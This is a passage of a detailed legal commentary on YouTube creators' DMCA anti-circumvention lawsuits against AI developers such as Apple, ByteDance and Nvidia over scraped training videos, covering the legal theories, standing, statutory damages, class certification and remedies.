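Apple's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that the two examples in section 1201(a)'s definition of circumvention, descrambling and decrypting a work, limit the broader verbs that follow, such as "avoid" and "bypass," because a word takes part of its meaning from the words around it. Section 1201(b) defines circumvention with much the same verbs but without the examples. Apple infers that section 1201(a) requires something close to decryption, meaning an affirmative act against the lock on a work, like breaking into a room to get a book.

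On this reading, a company doesn't circumvent a measure by ignoring it or complying with it, and Apple says the creators accuse it of nothing more. Apple argues that the cipher, session addresses and tokens work inside YouTube's player, so it had no need to deal with them if, as alleged, it operated outside the player. If it did deal with them, Apple argues, it complied with them, since the creators refer to "valid" links and file requests. The creators compare switching IP addresses to returning to a checkpoint "in a fresh disguise." Apple replies that it approached the checkpoint like any other user and YouTube let it through.

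Apple's claim that it simply ignored the measures looks weak at this stage. The creators allege that YouTube's servers check every request, so a request for the file from a program outside the player is still checked. Apple's reading also gives little effect to the word "otherwise," which comes between the statute's examples, descrambling and decrypting, and its broader verbs. The word suggests that people can circumvent a measure without doing either.

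Apple has more support for the idea that circumvention requires an act. Two New York decisions it cites, *DISH v. World Cable* (2012) and *LivePerson v. 24/7 Customer* (2015), limit the term to actions that disable or void a measure. Judge Stein likewise wrote that OpenAI had at most "disregarded the instructions" in Ziff Davis's robots.txt files. Switching IP addresses and generating signatures are acts, though Apple could argue that these acts disable nothing because YouTube's cipher keeps working for everyone else. But the encryption on VidAngel's discs also kept working after VidAngel copied the films, and the Ninth Circuit still found circumvention.

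Apple also argues that going straight to a public file address is not circumvention, no matter how a company learned the address. It cites *TD Ameritrade v. Matthews* (2017), in which an Alaska court dismissed a claim about unencrypted hard drives. Apple is probably right about the law, but the argument helps it only if YouTube keeps files at open, permanent addresses, which the creators deny.

### Borrowed passwords and genuine keys

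Apple's argument about compliance is stronger, because several courts have held that using a valid password or other key without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), the defendant entered the plaintiff's website with someone else's password. The New York court held that, because the password was valid, the defendant had bypassed permission to use the password system but not the system itself.

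The court in *World Cable* extended this reasoning to deception, comparing the defendants to people who lie to get a door opened and then steal the books inside. It held that they may violate other laws, but not the DMCA. In *Adobe v. A&S Electronics* (2015), a judge in Seeborg's district dismissed a claim about the unauthorized distribution of genuine Adobe license keys and did not let Adobe amend it. In *Burroughs v. Symco* (2011), a Georgia court gave the example of a thief with a stolen house key, who has no right to enter but uses the lock as its maker intended. Apple also cites a passage from *Nimmer on Copyright* that distinguishes hacking around a password from using an authorized one.

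This rule makes sense because the definition concerns what a person does to a measure. Without some limit, borrowing a friend's streaming password could violate section 1201. Contract and computer fraud law already cover many people who gain access without permission.

Saylor accepted the rule in the Suno case, but he had to reconcile it with *Disney v. VidAngel*, because VidAngel had also said that it "was given the key" when it bought its discs. The Ninth Circuit answered that only authorized players receive the keys. VidAngel had decrypted the discs with other software, so it had never used the authorized process. Saylor therefore distinguished using the authorized process without permission from replacing it with another one.

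All the borrowed-key decisions come from trial courts, so none binds Seeborg. *VidAngel* does bind him, and Apple has to show that its alleged conduct was closer to entering a borrowed password than to decrypting a disc with unlicensed software.

### Bots and disguises

Apple acknowledges that some courts have rejected the borrowed-key rule but calls them "a distinct minority." Rulings on bots are also hard to reconcile with a broad version of the rule. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, the CAPTCHA case, a California court ruled at an early stage for the ticket seller against a company whose software bought tickets automatically.

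A CAPTCHA is meant to let people in and keep software out, so software that solves one defeats its purpose, even though it has in one sense complied by giving the answer the test asks for. The creators can make the same argument about a token meant to show that a request comes from YouTube's player. Apple can respond that a password is also meant to identify someone, yet using another person's password is not circumvention under *I.M.S.* The cases give no clear test for when a false answer defeats the measure.

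Two rulings from July 2026 on Google's SearchGuard support the creators. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Engelmayer found it plausible in Reddit's suit that SerpApi had circumvented the system with a tool that used proxy servers and false browser identification. The creators similarly allege that Apple switched IP addresses to look like new visitors.

In the other ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. In a remark unnecessary to that result, she appeared to accept that "misrepresenting the device, software, or location" behind a query could be circumvention. Apple argues that the case differs because SerpApi had allegedly passed one browser's authorization to other browsers. But the creators allege that Apple reused YouTube's tokens outside the player that generated them, which sounds similar. Apple's argument is stronger for IP addresses, where nobody needs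 to use another visitor's authorization.

Apple can also cite the 2024 recommendation in which the Copyright Office doubted that methods of evading IP address limits were circumvention, but the two July rulings came later.

### Whether Apple borrowed a key or forged one

Ted Entertainment argues that the borrowed-key cases do not apply because YouTube never gave Apple a key. The license keys in *Adobe* were genuine and unmodified, whereas Apple allegedly used software that imitated YouTube's player to produce the credentials. The creators call this "reverse-engineering the lock to forge a key." They also say that unscrambling the file address is descrambling under the statute's plain meaning, and that switching IP addresses is at least a way to "avoid" or "bypass" a block.

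The forgery argument is good, but the creators weaken it in two places. They say that the defendant in *I.M.S.* got its login from the plaintiff. According to Saylor, the password had gone to a third party, so that defendant had no more right to its key than Apple had to its own. The creators also quote Saylor's statement that permission to use the authorized process "is not the subject of" the ban, as if it showed that valid credentials do not protect Apple. But Saylor was explaining why using an authorized process without permission is *not* circumvention, which is closer to Apple's position.

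The creators also allege several different acts involving tokens, saying that Apple "extracted, replicated, spoofed, or reused" them. Making a false token is forgery, while reusing a real one is more like borrowing a password, unless the judge follows Gonzalez Rogers's remark. The difference could decide this part of the claim, but the creators don't have to choose which act to allege yet because they haven't seen Apple's code.

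Apple could argue that YouTube gives everyone the key to the cipher, because it sends its player to any browser that opens a video. The creators can respond by citing *VidAngel*, where the court treated the keys as belonging to licensed DVD players even though anyone could buy one. A separate program that carries out the same steps as YouTube's player falls between these two positions, in the "gray area" that Saylor left open until there is more evidence.

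The Munich Regional Court found that Suno circumvented YouTube's cipher to get music from the site, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Suno had relied on an exception in European copyright law that requires lawful access to the work, and the court held that access gained by circumvention was not lawful. The court treated free streaming and downloading as different kinds of access, though its decision does not interpret section 1201.

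### Inferring the method from the number of videos

The creators can't see how Apple downloaded the videos, so they infer the method from the scale. Downloading the millions of videos on the Panda-70M list within a year would take thousands of downloads a day, and the creators say YouTube would have blocked that traffic unless Apple used a tool such as yt-dlp and kept changing its IP address.

This inference is strongest for the rolling cipher. If YouTube's servers reject every request without a valid signature, a program that fetched files outside the player must have produced or obtained one. The number of videos hardly matters, because the cipher applies to every download.

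The inference is weaker for IP blocking, since the creators don't know exactly where YouTube's limits are, how long Apple took or how many machines it used. They also allege that large-scale scraping triggered CAPTCHA tests and that Apple used new IP addresses to get past them. Apple reads the complaint as saying that the new addresses kept any test from appearing. If so, the creators would have to argue that preventing a test from appearing counts as avoiding it. A scraper that stays within YouTube's limits avoids tests without circumventing anything, but repeatedly changing IP addresses to avoid them is harder to defend.

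ByteDance challenged the inference in its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026). Its lawyers wrote that the creators had not identified which measure protected which video, which tool ByteDance used or how it got past any particular measure. The complaint mentioned yt-dlp only as an "example." The lawyers also argued that Suno had at least named its tools during discovery, yet Saylor still could not tell whether those tools circumvented the cipher.

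ByteDance also cited *Tanzer v. Adobe*, an August 2026 decision from the same court. The judge dismissed that case because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to infer that Adobe trained its model on their works. The creators are in a stronger position when a company has named a dataset that lists their videos. This connects the company to the videos but does not show how the company got them.

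Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon told a Seattle court the creators had failed to link its generator to particular datasets, which made their allegations "entirely speculative." Without a dataset, the creators cannot use the number of videos to infer a download method. Their case against Apple is stronger on this point because the paper describing Apple's model names a dataset, Panda-70M.

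On 2 October 2026, a week before Seeborg's ruling, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to dismiss the ByteDance suit. (The DVD case *Corley* is named after a defendant, not the judge.) According to Law360, she found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reported that the suit concerns models such as MagicVideo, which makes videos from text and images.

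ByteDance argued that the missing details about tools and methods alone justified dismissing the case. The claim survived, so Corley evidently did not require the creators to identify the exact tool at this stage. That seems sensible, because a company could otherwise defeat a claim by keeping its methods secret. But "at least some" leaves open whether she found the allegations sufficient for all five measures.

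Other judges have also required little detail. Hellerstein held that the record companies had plausibly alleged circumvention by Udio under the ordinary pleading rule, without examining how yt-dlp works. The record companies' complaint named the tool Udio had allegedly used, so Corley's ruling is more useful to creators who can only guess which tool a company used.

### Who the circumventor is

Section 1201(a)(1) applies to the person who circumvents, and an AI company might not have downloaded its training videos itself. Reddit's suit is the closest guide to that situation. According to Law360's *Reddit, Inc. v. SerpApi LLC et al*, Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results, and argued that Reddit's accusations of improper data collection concerned only the scraping companies.

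Judge Engelmayer disagreed, holding that Perplexity was plausibly a direct circumventor because it set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself," as Loeb & Loeb reported. On that reasoning, an AI developer that ran yt-dlp could not avoid liability by pointing out that others wrote the program.

A developer would have a better defense than Perplexity if a contractor it hired ran the downloads. The creators could still argue that the developer controlled the work by choosing the videos and the method, or that the contractor acted as its agent. Either argument would depend on the contract and the developer's instructions.

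The creators' position is weakest if the developer bought or received copies that someone else had already made. As ByteDance points out, the Fifth Circuit held in *MGE UPS Systems v. GE* (2010) that the circumvention ban does not cover what people do with a work after someone has circumvented the measure protecting it. Training on a file that another company ripped might infringe copyright, but it would probably not violate section 1201(a)(1) unless the developer had some further link to the ripping.

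That defense is less likely to succeed for Apple because Panda-70M is a list of links, and its users can't train on it until someone downloads the videos. Even if Snap circumvented YouTube's measures when it compiled the dataset, as the creators allege in their separate suit, each later download would be a new act, and the person who made it could also be liable.

### Whose authority counts

Under the statute, circumvention depends on whether the copyright owner authorized the act, but YouTube runs the measures. ByteDance argues that creators should not be able to sue over measures they do not own or control. Otherwise, it says, any blogger on Medium or musician on Spotify could sue to enforce the platform's security. It contrasts the creators with Blizzard, which owned both World of Warcraft and the software that protected it. It also cites *EchoStar v. Viewtech* (2008), in which a California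 court inferred that the plaintiff had authority to control the measures protecting its programs.

The statute does not require the copyright owner to run the measure. Reddit (2026) argued in its case that owners need no role in designing, implementing or operating one, and Engelmayer held that an owner's broad authorization is enough. According to internetcases, he gave weight to license terms that let partners such as Google protect Reddit's data by technical means. The YouTube creators say they delegated this work to YouTube, and Corley let their claim against ByteDance proceed.

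The same wording limits what YouTube can forbid through section 1201. A creator who rips their own video from YouTube may breach its terms of service, but this isn't circumvention because the copyright owner has authorized the download. A company with YouTube's permission to download videos would probably still have to show that the uploaders had given YouTube the right to grant that permission.

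Apple argues that it had permission because YouTube's terms require creators to let all users access their videos. That argument has the same weakness as VidAngel's, because the license covers watching through YouTube's service and the creators say Apple went outside that service. Apple would need to show that the owners' permission covered the method it used as well as the videos.

### What discovery would have to show

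The tool's name would not settle the issue, just as it did not in Suno's case. Experts can study yt-dlp's public code, but YouTube changes its cipher regularly, so they would also need to know which version the company used and when.

For the cipher and tokens, the parties would have to establish whether the software made its own credentials, reused ones that YouTube had issued or reached the files without any. Apple's code could show part of this, but only YouTube's records could confirm what its servers required at the time. The creators could lose on a particular measure if the servers accepted requests without it.

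For IP blocking and CAPTCHAs, the most useful evidence would be logs of YouTube refusing a request and the same program continuing from another address. Internal messages about avoiding blocks would also help, because companies sometimes use many addresses for ordinary reasons, such as spreading work across rented servers. If the logs show no refusals, Apple could argue that it had nothing to get around.

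The creators would then have to connect those acts to Apple and to their own videos. If a contractor did the downloading, its instructions from Apple could matter more than its code. If the 508 listed videos came from a collection that another company had already downloaded, the creators could lose under section 1201 even if they proved that Apple trained on every one of them.

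## Harm, damages and what a court could order

The creators must prove both that Apple circumvented YouTube's measures and that this injured them. Section 1203(a) allows a suit by "any person injured by a violation" of section 1201. Article III of the Constitution separately requires every plaintiff in federal court to have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot remove this requirement just by making something unlawful and letting people sue over it.

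Apple did not argue lack of injury in its three arguments for dismissal. It can still raise that constitutional objection, because standing requires an injury and a federal court has no power to decide a case if the plaintiff lacks standing. ByteDance argued lack of standing at length in its own case.

### The harms the creators plead

The creators allege six kinds of harm in their case against ByteDance. Four depend on views: advertising revenue, a share of YouTube Premium subscription income, progress toward joining YouTube's revenue-sharing Partner Program, and the extra promotion that YouTube's algorithm gives to popular videos. The other two are harm to the market for their videos and loss of control over them.

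ByteDance replied that a download can't count as a lost view, because software collecting files for training is not an audience and downloading a video did not stop anyone from watching it on YouTube. ByteDance also thought it implausible that, without circumvention, it would have played more than 100 million clips through YouTube's player with the advertisements running, since it might have done without the clips.

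This is a good objection to the four harms based on views. The creators strengthened it in their April complaint against Apple, where Ted Entertainment said that Apple's models "are not 'watching' YouTube." The Partner Program theory also fits these plaintiffs badly, because their channels far exceed the program's entry requirements.

The licensing theory is more promising. A company that wants videos for training and cannot download them freely might pay for them, and the creators told Seeborg's court that licensing video for AI training is "an emerging and recognized market." They say Apple deprived them of fees and slowed the market's growth by showing that scraping was an alternative. ByteDance objected that the creators in its case had identified no comparable license, offered price or lost deal. It cited *Oracle v. SAP* (2014), in which the Ninth Circuit required objective evidence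 of what a hypothetical license would have cost. But that decision concerned how much a plaintiff could recover after a trial. A creator may be able to show that a market exists well before they can put a price on a particular video.

Loss of control is harder to measure. In the Apple complaint, the creators describe it as losing the ability to decide whether future uses of their work "align with their values" and which products they are associated with. ByteDance says this restates the licensing theory, because ByteDance left the videos on YouTube and the creators could still exploit them.

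### Whether circumvention caused the harm

ByteDance objects more broadly that all of these losses came from copying the videos and training on them, which section 1201(a) does not regulate, rather than from circumvention. Like Apple before it, ByteDance pointed out that the creators ask for an injunction against infringement but have not sued for infringement.

The creators answer that the losses would not have happened without the circumvention. That seems reasonable, because if someone breaks a lock to take a film reel, the break-in causes the owner's loss even if the lock was worth little. On ByteDance's view, few copyright owners could ever sue over circumvention, because getting past a digital lock rarely harms the owner until someone uses the work it protected.

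ByteDance also argued that the phrase "injured by a violation" excludes the creators because YouTube owns the measures. It relied on *VidAngel v. ClearPlay* (2023), in which a Utah court considered a plaintiff's lack of any relationship to the measure. The creators say that case differs because they own the copyrights in the videos that YouTube's measures protect.

Courts have disagreed about injury in related AI cases. In 2024 a court dismissed a suit in which the news publisher Raw Story accused OpenAI of removing copyright information from articles used to train ChatGPT. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024), the court found no concrete injury because the publisher had not alleged any actual harm. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge in Seeborg's district accepted that infringement was an injury and could be traced to the removal of such information. ByteDance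 argued that *Kadrey* was different because section 1202(b), the ban on removing copyright information, expressly refers to infringement, while section 1201(a) does not. The closest precedent for the creators was the Reddit case, where Judge Engelmayer found standing for a claim under section 1201.

Judge Corley found that the creators "plausibly allege they've been harmed," Law360 reported. A damages claim can proceed on one adequate theory of harm, so her decision does not establish all six theories. The creators will later need evidence for whichever theory they rely on.

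### What the statute allows per act

A plaintiff who wins can recover actual damages, plus any profits the defendant made from the violation that are not already counted in those damages. Neither would be easy to prove here. A missing view is probably worth a few cents at most, and the creators have not named an Apple product that earns money from the model.

Under section 1203(c)(3)(A), the plaintiff can instead choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. These are "not less than $200 or more than $2,500 per act of circumvention," and the court sets the amount it considers just within that range. The plaintiff does not have to prove the size of the loss but, as ByteDance stressed, must still have been injured.

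The $150,000 figure in some accounts of these suits is the most a court can award per work for willful copyright infringement, which is a different claim. The creators call Apple's violations willful, but section 1201 damages have no higher range for willfulness. A court can triple an award against a defendant that commits another violation within three years of losing an earlier case. It can also reduce or cancel damages if the defendant proves that it didn't know it was breaking the law and had no reason to believe it was. Apple might try that defense, since few courts had considered YouTube's measures when its paper appeared in December 2024. Underhill's 2022 ruling against Yout would weaken that argument.

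In April the creators asked for statutory damages "up to the maximum allowed by law per violation," without giving a total. They put the amount in dispute at more than $5 million, but that is just the threshold for bringing many class actions in federal court.

### An example with one million videos

If a company circumvents YouTube's measures to download one video once, and a court treats this as one act, the award would be between $200 and $2,500. If it did the same for one million videos, the total would be between $200 million and $2.5 billion.

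Those totals are based on one act per video. The table shows how other ways of counting would change them for the same million videos. It uses 23 clips per video, roughly the average in Panda-70M, and 1,000 videos per download session. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast of what any company will pay.

| What counts as one act | Number of acts | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
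| Each clip | 23 million | $4.6 billion | $57.5 billion |
| Each of five measures, for each video | 5 million | $1 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Each video | 1 million | $200 million | $2.5 billion |
| Each download session | 1,000 | $200,000 | $2.5 million |
| Use of one tool | 1 | $200 | $2,500 |

The creators favor counting by clip, which is hard to defend if Apple downloaded each video once and then cut it into clips. At the other extreme, a company could argue that running one program was one act, however many videos it downloaded. The statute also sets damages per "device" and "product," but those words fit the ban on trafficking, under which a seller might pay for each tool sold. A company that only uses a tool is liable for its acts of circumvention.

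The right count may depend on which measure the company circumvented. Each video has its own scrambled address, so defeating the rolling cipher looks like one act per video. But one new IP address might let a scraper download thousands of videos before YouTube blocks it again. If IP blocking were the only measure that qualified as an access control, a court might count the IP address switches instead, and the total could be closer to the one in the session row. So even if the creators win, the damages could vary greatly depending on which of the five measures qualify.

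The constitutional right to due process can also limit very large awards. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million unlawful robocalls, which came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 each. The Ninth Circuit held that a combined award can violate due process even when the amount per violation is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this one did. Apple could make the same argument about an award based on millions of downloads.

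### The Course Hero verdict

Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) said that a major DMCA verdict from the first half of the year "could hint at what's to come" in AI litigation. This was probably the verdict in *Post University v. Learneo*. A Connecticut jury found that Course Hero, a homework-help site owned by Learneo, had published the university's exams and assignments without permission. The site had also added its own name to them in banners, logos and watermarks, according to Bloomberg Government's *College Wins $75 Million in Course Hero Copyright Verdict* (2026).

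The judgment awarded $25,000 for each of 3,015 DMCA violations, about $75.4 million in total, according to BYU's *Movement in Post Case*. The university received $114.85 for copyright infringement. Per-violation damages can evidently far exceed an award for infringement of the same materials, which is why the verdict interests people following the AI cases.

The amounts do not apply to the YouTube suits, though. The jury found violations of section 1202, which protects copyright information such as an author's name and has a range of damages ten times higher than section 1201's. Under section 1201, the same number of violations would bring between $603,000 and about $7.5 million. The Course Hero award may also shrink, because Learneo asked the judge to reduce it as grossly disproportionate to the actual damages, or else to order a new trial.

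In April 2026 a North Carolina judge refused to undo a $4 million DMCA verdict for Philips against the service company Transtate Equipment. *NC Judge Won't Undo $4M Philips Copyright Verdict* (Weld, 2026) reported that the judge found a "firm basis" in the trial evidence for the jury's statutory damages. To support such an award, the YouTube creators would need reliable evidence of how many videos Apple downloaded and how it downloaded them.

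### Why class approval decides the stakes

Without a class, the Apple case covers at most the 508 listed videos that belong to the three plaintiffs, plus any others they can show Apple took. If each video counts as one act, damages for the 508 would be between $101,600 and $1.27 million. Fisher would receive between $1,600 and $20,000 for his eight videos, far less than the cost of litigating against Apple, although a court can order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

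If a class covered every video in Panda-70M, damages would range from about $620 million to $7.7 billion. The actual number would be lower, because the proposed class includes only people and companies in the United States and Apple may not have downloaded every video. Still, class approval could increase Apple's potential damages more than a thousandfold.

To approve a class for damages, Seeborg would have to find that common questions predominate over individual ones. Ted Entertainment proposes five: whether YouTube's measures control access, whether Apple circumvented them, whether it did so knowingly and for commercial gain, whether it acquired the videos listed in its datasets, and whether the class suffered damages. The first looks most clearly common, because YouTube allegedly applied its measures automatically to every video that class members uploaded.

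Apple's best response would probably start with ownership, because whoever runs a channel may not own everything on it. Many owners have no registration to help show what they own.

Whether Apple had authority to download the videos can also vary. YouTube lets creators publish under a Creative Commons license that permits reuse, and Apple could argue that those creators had authorized it to download their videos. The creators could answer that permission to reuse a video does not include permission to defeat YouTube's measures. Either way, the issue would arise for only some class members.

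A court would also need to know which videos Apple downloaded. In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court held that every class member must have standing to recover damages, so a creator whose video Apple never downloaded would recover no damages. Complete download logs would make this easy to resolve. Without them, the parties might have to argue over whether Apple downloaded each video and which measures protected it at the time. ByteDance has already argued that courts must examine access controls work by work and measure by measure.

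The creators may have less in common on damages than they suggest, because a small channel that earns no advertising revenue cannot lose any. They would probably do better to rely on the loss of a licensing market, which affects large and small channels similarly. Statutory damages also help, since the court would not have to calculate each creator's loss.

Seeborg could approve a class for an injunction only. That would avoid the predominance requirement but leave most of the money out of the case.

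### The time limit

Section 507(b) of the Copyright Act gives creators three years to sue after a claim accrues. The three plaintiffs seem to have met that deadline. Snap released Panda-70M in 2024, so any downloads Apple made from it happened less than three years before the April 2026 complaint. The creators also allege that Apple used other, unnamed datasets, and downloads from those could be older.

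Courts in the Ninth Circuit generally count the time limit for suing from when a copyright owner discovered the violation or reasonably should have. Scraping is hard to notice, so this could give creators longer to sue. Apple could argue that they could have learned what they needed to know from its December 2024 paper, though few YouTubers are likely to read research papers on video generation. The creators left it to the court to decide when the class period starts, taking into account any concealment by Apple.

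Other creators do not have to sue immediately, because a proposed class action normally pauses the time limit for the individual claims of the people it would cover. If Seeborg refused to approve the class, the time limit would start running again and they would have to sue separately. The pause does not let them start a new class action after the deadline, so a refusal late in the case could leave many small creators with claims too small to pursue individually.

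### Destroying the files, and perhaps the model

The creators also want the court to impound and destroy the video files that Apple obtained through circumvention. Apple argued in a footnote that this would be improper because the DMCA does not cover what people do with material after circumvention. Ted Entertainment replied that Apple was confusing the conduct that makes a company liable with the remedies a court can order. It cited section 1203(b)(1), which permits injunctions "to prevent or restrain a violation," and *Apple v. Psystar* (2011).

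The YouTube creators cite a case that Apple won against Psystar, which sold computers that ran Apple's operating system without permission. The Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that the creators describe as ordering the destruction of infringing products under the DMCA. The precedent is somewhat less helpful to them than it sounds, because Apple had also proved copyright infringement, which the creators have not claimed.

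Under section 1203(b)(6), a court that finds a violation can order the destruction of "any device or product involved in the violation" that the violator still has. A program written to defeat YouTube's cipher would easily fit those words. It is less clear that a downloaded video does, since the video is what the violation produced. For infringement, section 503 explicitly lets courts order the destruction of unlawful copies, and Apple could argue that Congress made the difference deliberately. The creators' best reply is that section 1203(b)(1) gives judges broad discretion over the terms of an injunction, but they would have to explain how deleting old files prevents or restrains a violation that is already complete.

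An order against the trained model would be even harder to get. The model is a step further from the circumvention, and the destruction request that the creators defended in August covers only the video files. The creators also allege that once a model has trained on content, that content becomes part of its neural network and is "not capable of deletion or retraction." This supports their claim that money alone cannot repair the harm. But if it is true, Apple could not remove 508 videos from the model and would have to retrain it without them or destroy it. A judge might well consider that excessive when those videos are such a small part of the dataset. The argument for such an order would be stronger if the class covered most of the training data.

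US regulators have made companies delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition models developed with users' photos. The order shows that deletion is a practical remedy, but it settled a consumer deception case, so it doesn't show that section 1203 permits that remedy.

An injunction against further circumvention would fit the statute best. To get one, the creators would need to show that Apple is likely to scrape their videos again, because standing to seek damages for past downloads does not give them standing to seek an injunction.

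## Which claims have survived, case by case, and where fair use comes in

Judges have ruled on the circumvention claims against four makers of video generators, and the creators have won every time. Four more companies are waiting for a decision. The table lists these suits and others over scraped video that rely on different claims. Most of the court and judge names in it come from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map showing 138 US suits as of 29 August 2026.

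| Suit | Court and judge | Main claim | Latest ruling or step | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Entertainment v. Apple | Northern California, Seeborg | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss denied, 9 October 2026 | Going ahead |
| Ted Entertainment v. ByteDance | Northern California, Corley | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss denied, 2 October 2026 | Going ahead |
| Ted Entertainment v. Snap | Central California, Birotte | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss denied, 19 August 2026 | Going ahead |
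| Ace Cam and Businessing v. Runway | Southern New York, Kaplan | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss denied, reported 3 November 2026 | Going ahead |
| Ted Entertainment v. OpenAI | Northern California, Freeman | Section 1201(a) | Hearing set for 17 December 2026 | Awaiting ruling |
| Ted Entertainment v. Nvidia | Northern California, Davila | Section 1201(a) | Hearing on 23 July 2026 | Awaiting ruling |
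| Ted Entertainment v. Meta | Northern California, Tigar | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss filed by mid-May 2026 | Awaiting ruling |
| Ted Entertainment v. Amazon | Western Washington, Whitehead | Section 1201(a) | Motion to dismiss filed in 2026 | Awaiting ruling |
| Millette v. OpenAI | Northern California, then Southern New York, Stein | State-law claims | State-law claims dismissed, 24 March 2025 | Moved to New York |
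| Millette v. Nvidia | Northern California | State-law claims | Dropped, 24 March 2025 | Over |
| Millette v. Google | Northern California | State-law claims | Dropped by June 2025 | Over |
| Disney v. MiniMax | Central California, Blumenfeld | Infringement | Listed as open, 29 August 2026 | Pending |
| Strike 3 v. Meta | Northern California, Lee | Infringement | Motion to dismiss denied, 2026 | Going ahead |

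As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling on the motions by Nvidia, Meta or Amazon.

### The undecided circumvention suits

The case against Nvidia is the oldest of Ted Entertainment's seven cases, and its judge, Edward Davila, has sounded the most doubtful. The creators accuse Nvidia of scraping YouTube to train its Cosmos model. They allege that Nvidia said in May 2024 that it had downloaded 38.5 million video URLs, according to Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping*. That is at least ten times the number of videos in Panda-70M. But a URL is only an address, so the creators still have to show that Nvidia fetched the videos.

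Nvidia's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss* (2026) led the creators to amend their complaint. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entmt Inc v NVIDIA* compared the two versions and found that most of the changes concerned access controls. Nvidia still sought dismissal. In a May reply, summarized in MLex's *Nvidia pushes to dismiss amended US DMCA claims over YouTube scraping* (2026), it said the creators do not dispute that anyone with an internet connection can watch their videos.

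At the July hearing, Davila pressed the creators on whether their case is about copyright infringement (Miller, 2026, *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute*). If he decides that their complaint is about copying, he could class YouTube's measures as copy controls and dismiss the claim. But the hearing was before Birotte, Corley and Seeborg ruled for the creators. Corley and Seeborg sit in Davila's own district, and although he does not have to follow them, he would probably have to explain why he disagreed.

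Meta makes the same argument about copy controls. It also argues that the creators have no standing under the Constitution or section 1203(a), according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA case based on YouTube videos* (2026). ByteDance made similar arguments about injury and lost.

The case against Amazon is in Seattle, where Ninth Circuit precedent also binds the judge. Amazon's argument that nothing links its generator to particular datasets could therefore matter more than its reading of the statute. The creators' case against OpenAI has a similar gap. OpenAI has disclosed only that it trained Sora on "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls." Ted Entertainment infers from that phrase that OpenAI used four well-known video datasets, including Panda-70M.

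According to the creators, OpenAI argues that YouTube's measures may not have existed when OpenAI fetched the videos, an argument Apple did not make. The answer could differ by measure. The RIAA was already complaining in 2019 about tools that defeat the rolling cipher, but YouTube may have added other measures later. OpenAI also says that a sophisticated user can find a video's file address with a browser, and that YouTube's IP controls only slowed requests down. Judge Beth Labson Freeman can't resolve these factual disputes on a motion to dismiss, but she can decide whether the creators have alleged enough about timing.

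Other creators have filed overlapping suits. *Gardner v. Runway* (2026) accuses Runway of extracting copyrighted YouTube videos to train its model. *Chmura v. Snap* (2026) alleges that nobody could obtain files at the scale AI training needs without bypassing YouTube's controls. The Chmura complaint describes those controls as designed to prevent "bulk extraction." That description helps explain why a company would have to defeat them, but it also makes them sound like copy controls. The proposed classes in these suits may include many of the same people, so a settlement in one could affect the others.

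None of Ted Entertainment's suits names Google, which owns YouTube. The circumvention theory would fit Google poorly, because Google runs the protection measures itself and uploaders license their videos to YouTube. A creator who objected to Google's training would more naturally argue that it exceeded that license.

### Copyright infringement

Copyright infringement is the obvious claim against a company that copies videos without permission, but most YouTubers have not registered their videos. US creators can register after they discover the copying and then sue, but by then they have usually lost the right to statutory damages and legal fees, which the law generally denies for infringement that began before registration. They would have to prove their actual losses or the company's profits from their work, and either amount could be tiny for one video among millions.

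Registering every video in advance is expensive for a busy channel. A standard online application has usually cost $65 in recent years, so registering Ted Entertainment's 5,800 videos separately would have cost about $377,000. A studio that releases a few dozen films a year can easily afford to register them all.

The same rule can shrink a class action. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covered about 480,000 works, although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Some of those copies were duplicates, but the class also excluded books whose owners had not registered them in time. A class of YouTubers would probably lose a much larger share of its members.

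The main infringement suits over video therefore come from companies with registered catalogs. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery are suing MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo video generator. Disney and Universal are also suing Midjourney, which generates images and short videos. The studios can also show the court outputs that contain famous characters, an advantage most YouTubers lack. A generator trained on a golf lesson is unlikely to produce anything viewers would recognize as that lesson, so a YouTuber would have to rely mostly on the copying done before and during training.

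The adult-film company Strike 3 Holdings and a co-plaintiff have sued Meta for up to $359 million, accusing it of using the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download over 2,300 of their films for AI training, according to Wirebyte's *Judge Denies Meta's Motion to Dismiss Copyright Lawsuit*. The sum is roughly $150,000 per film, the maximum for willful infringement. At a February hearing, Judge Eumi Lee said the exhibits showed alleged copying that could "arguably go beyond mere coincidence," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seems Leery of Meta's Bid to Toss Porn Copyright Suit* (2026). She later let the case proceed.

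Strike 3's suit shows how the source of the videos affects the choice of claim. Whoever shares a file on BitTorrent has usually already removed any access control, so there is nothing left to circumvent and infringement is the natural claim. Creators whose videos were taken from YouTube can point to YouTube's protective measures and claim circumvention instead.

### Unjust enrichment and unfair competition

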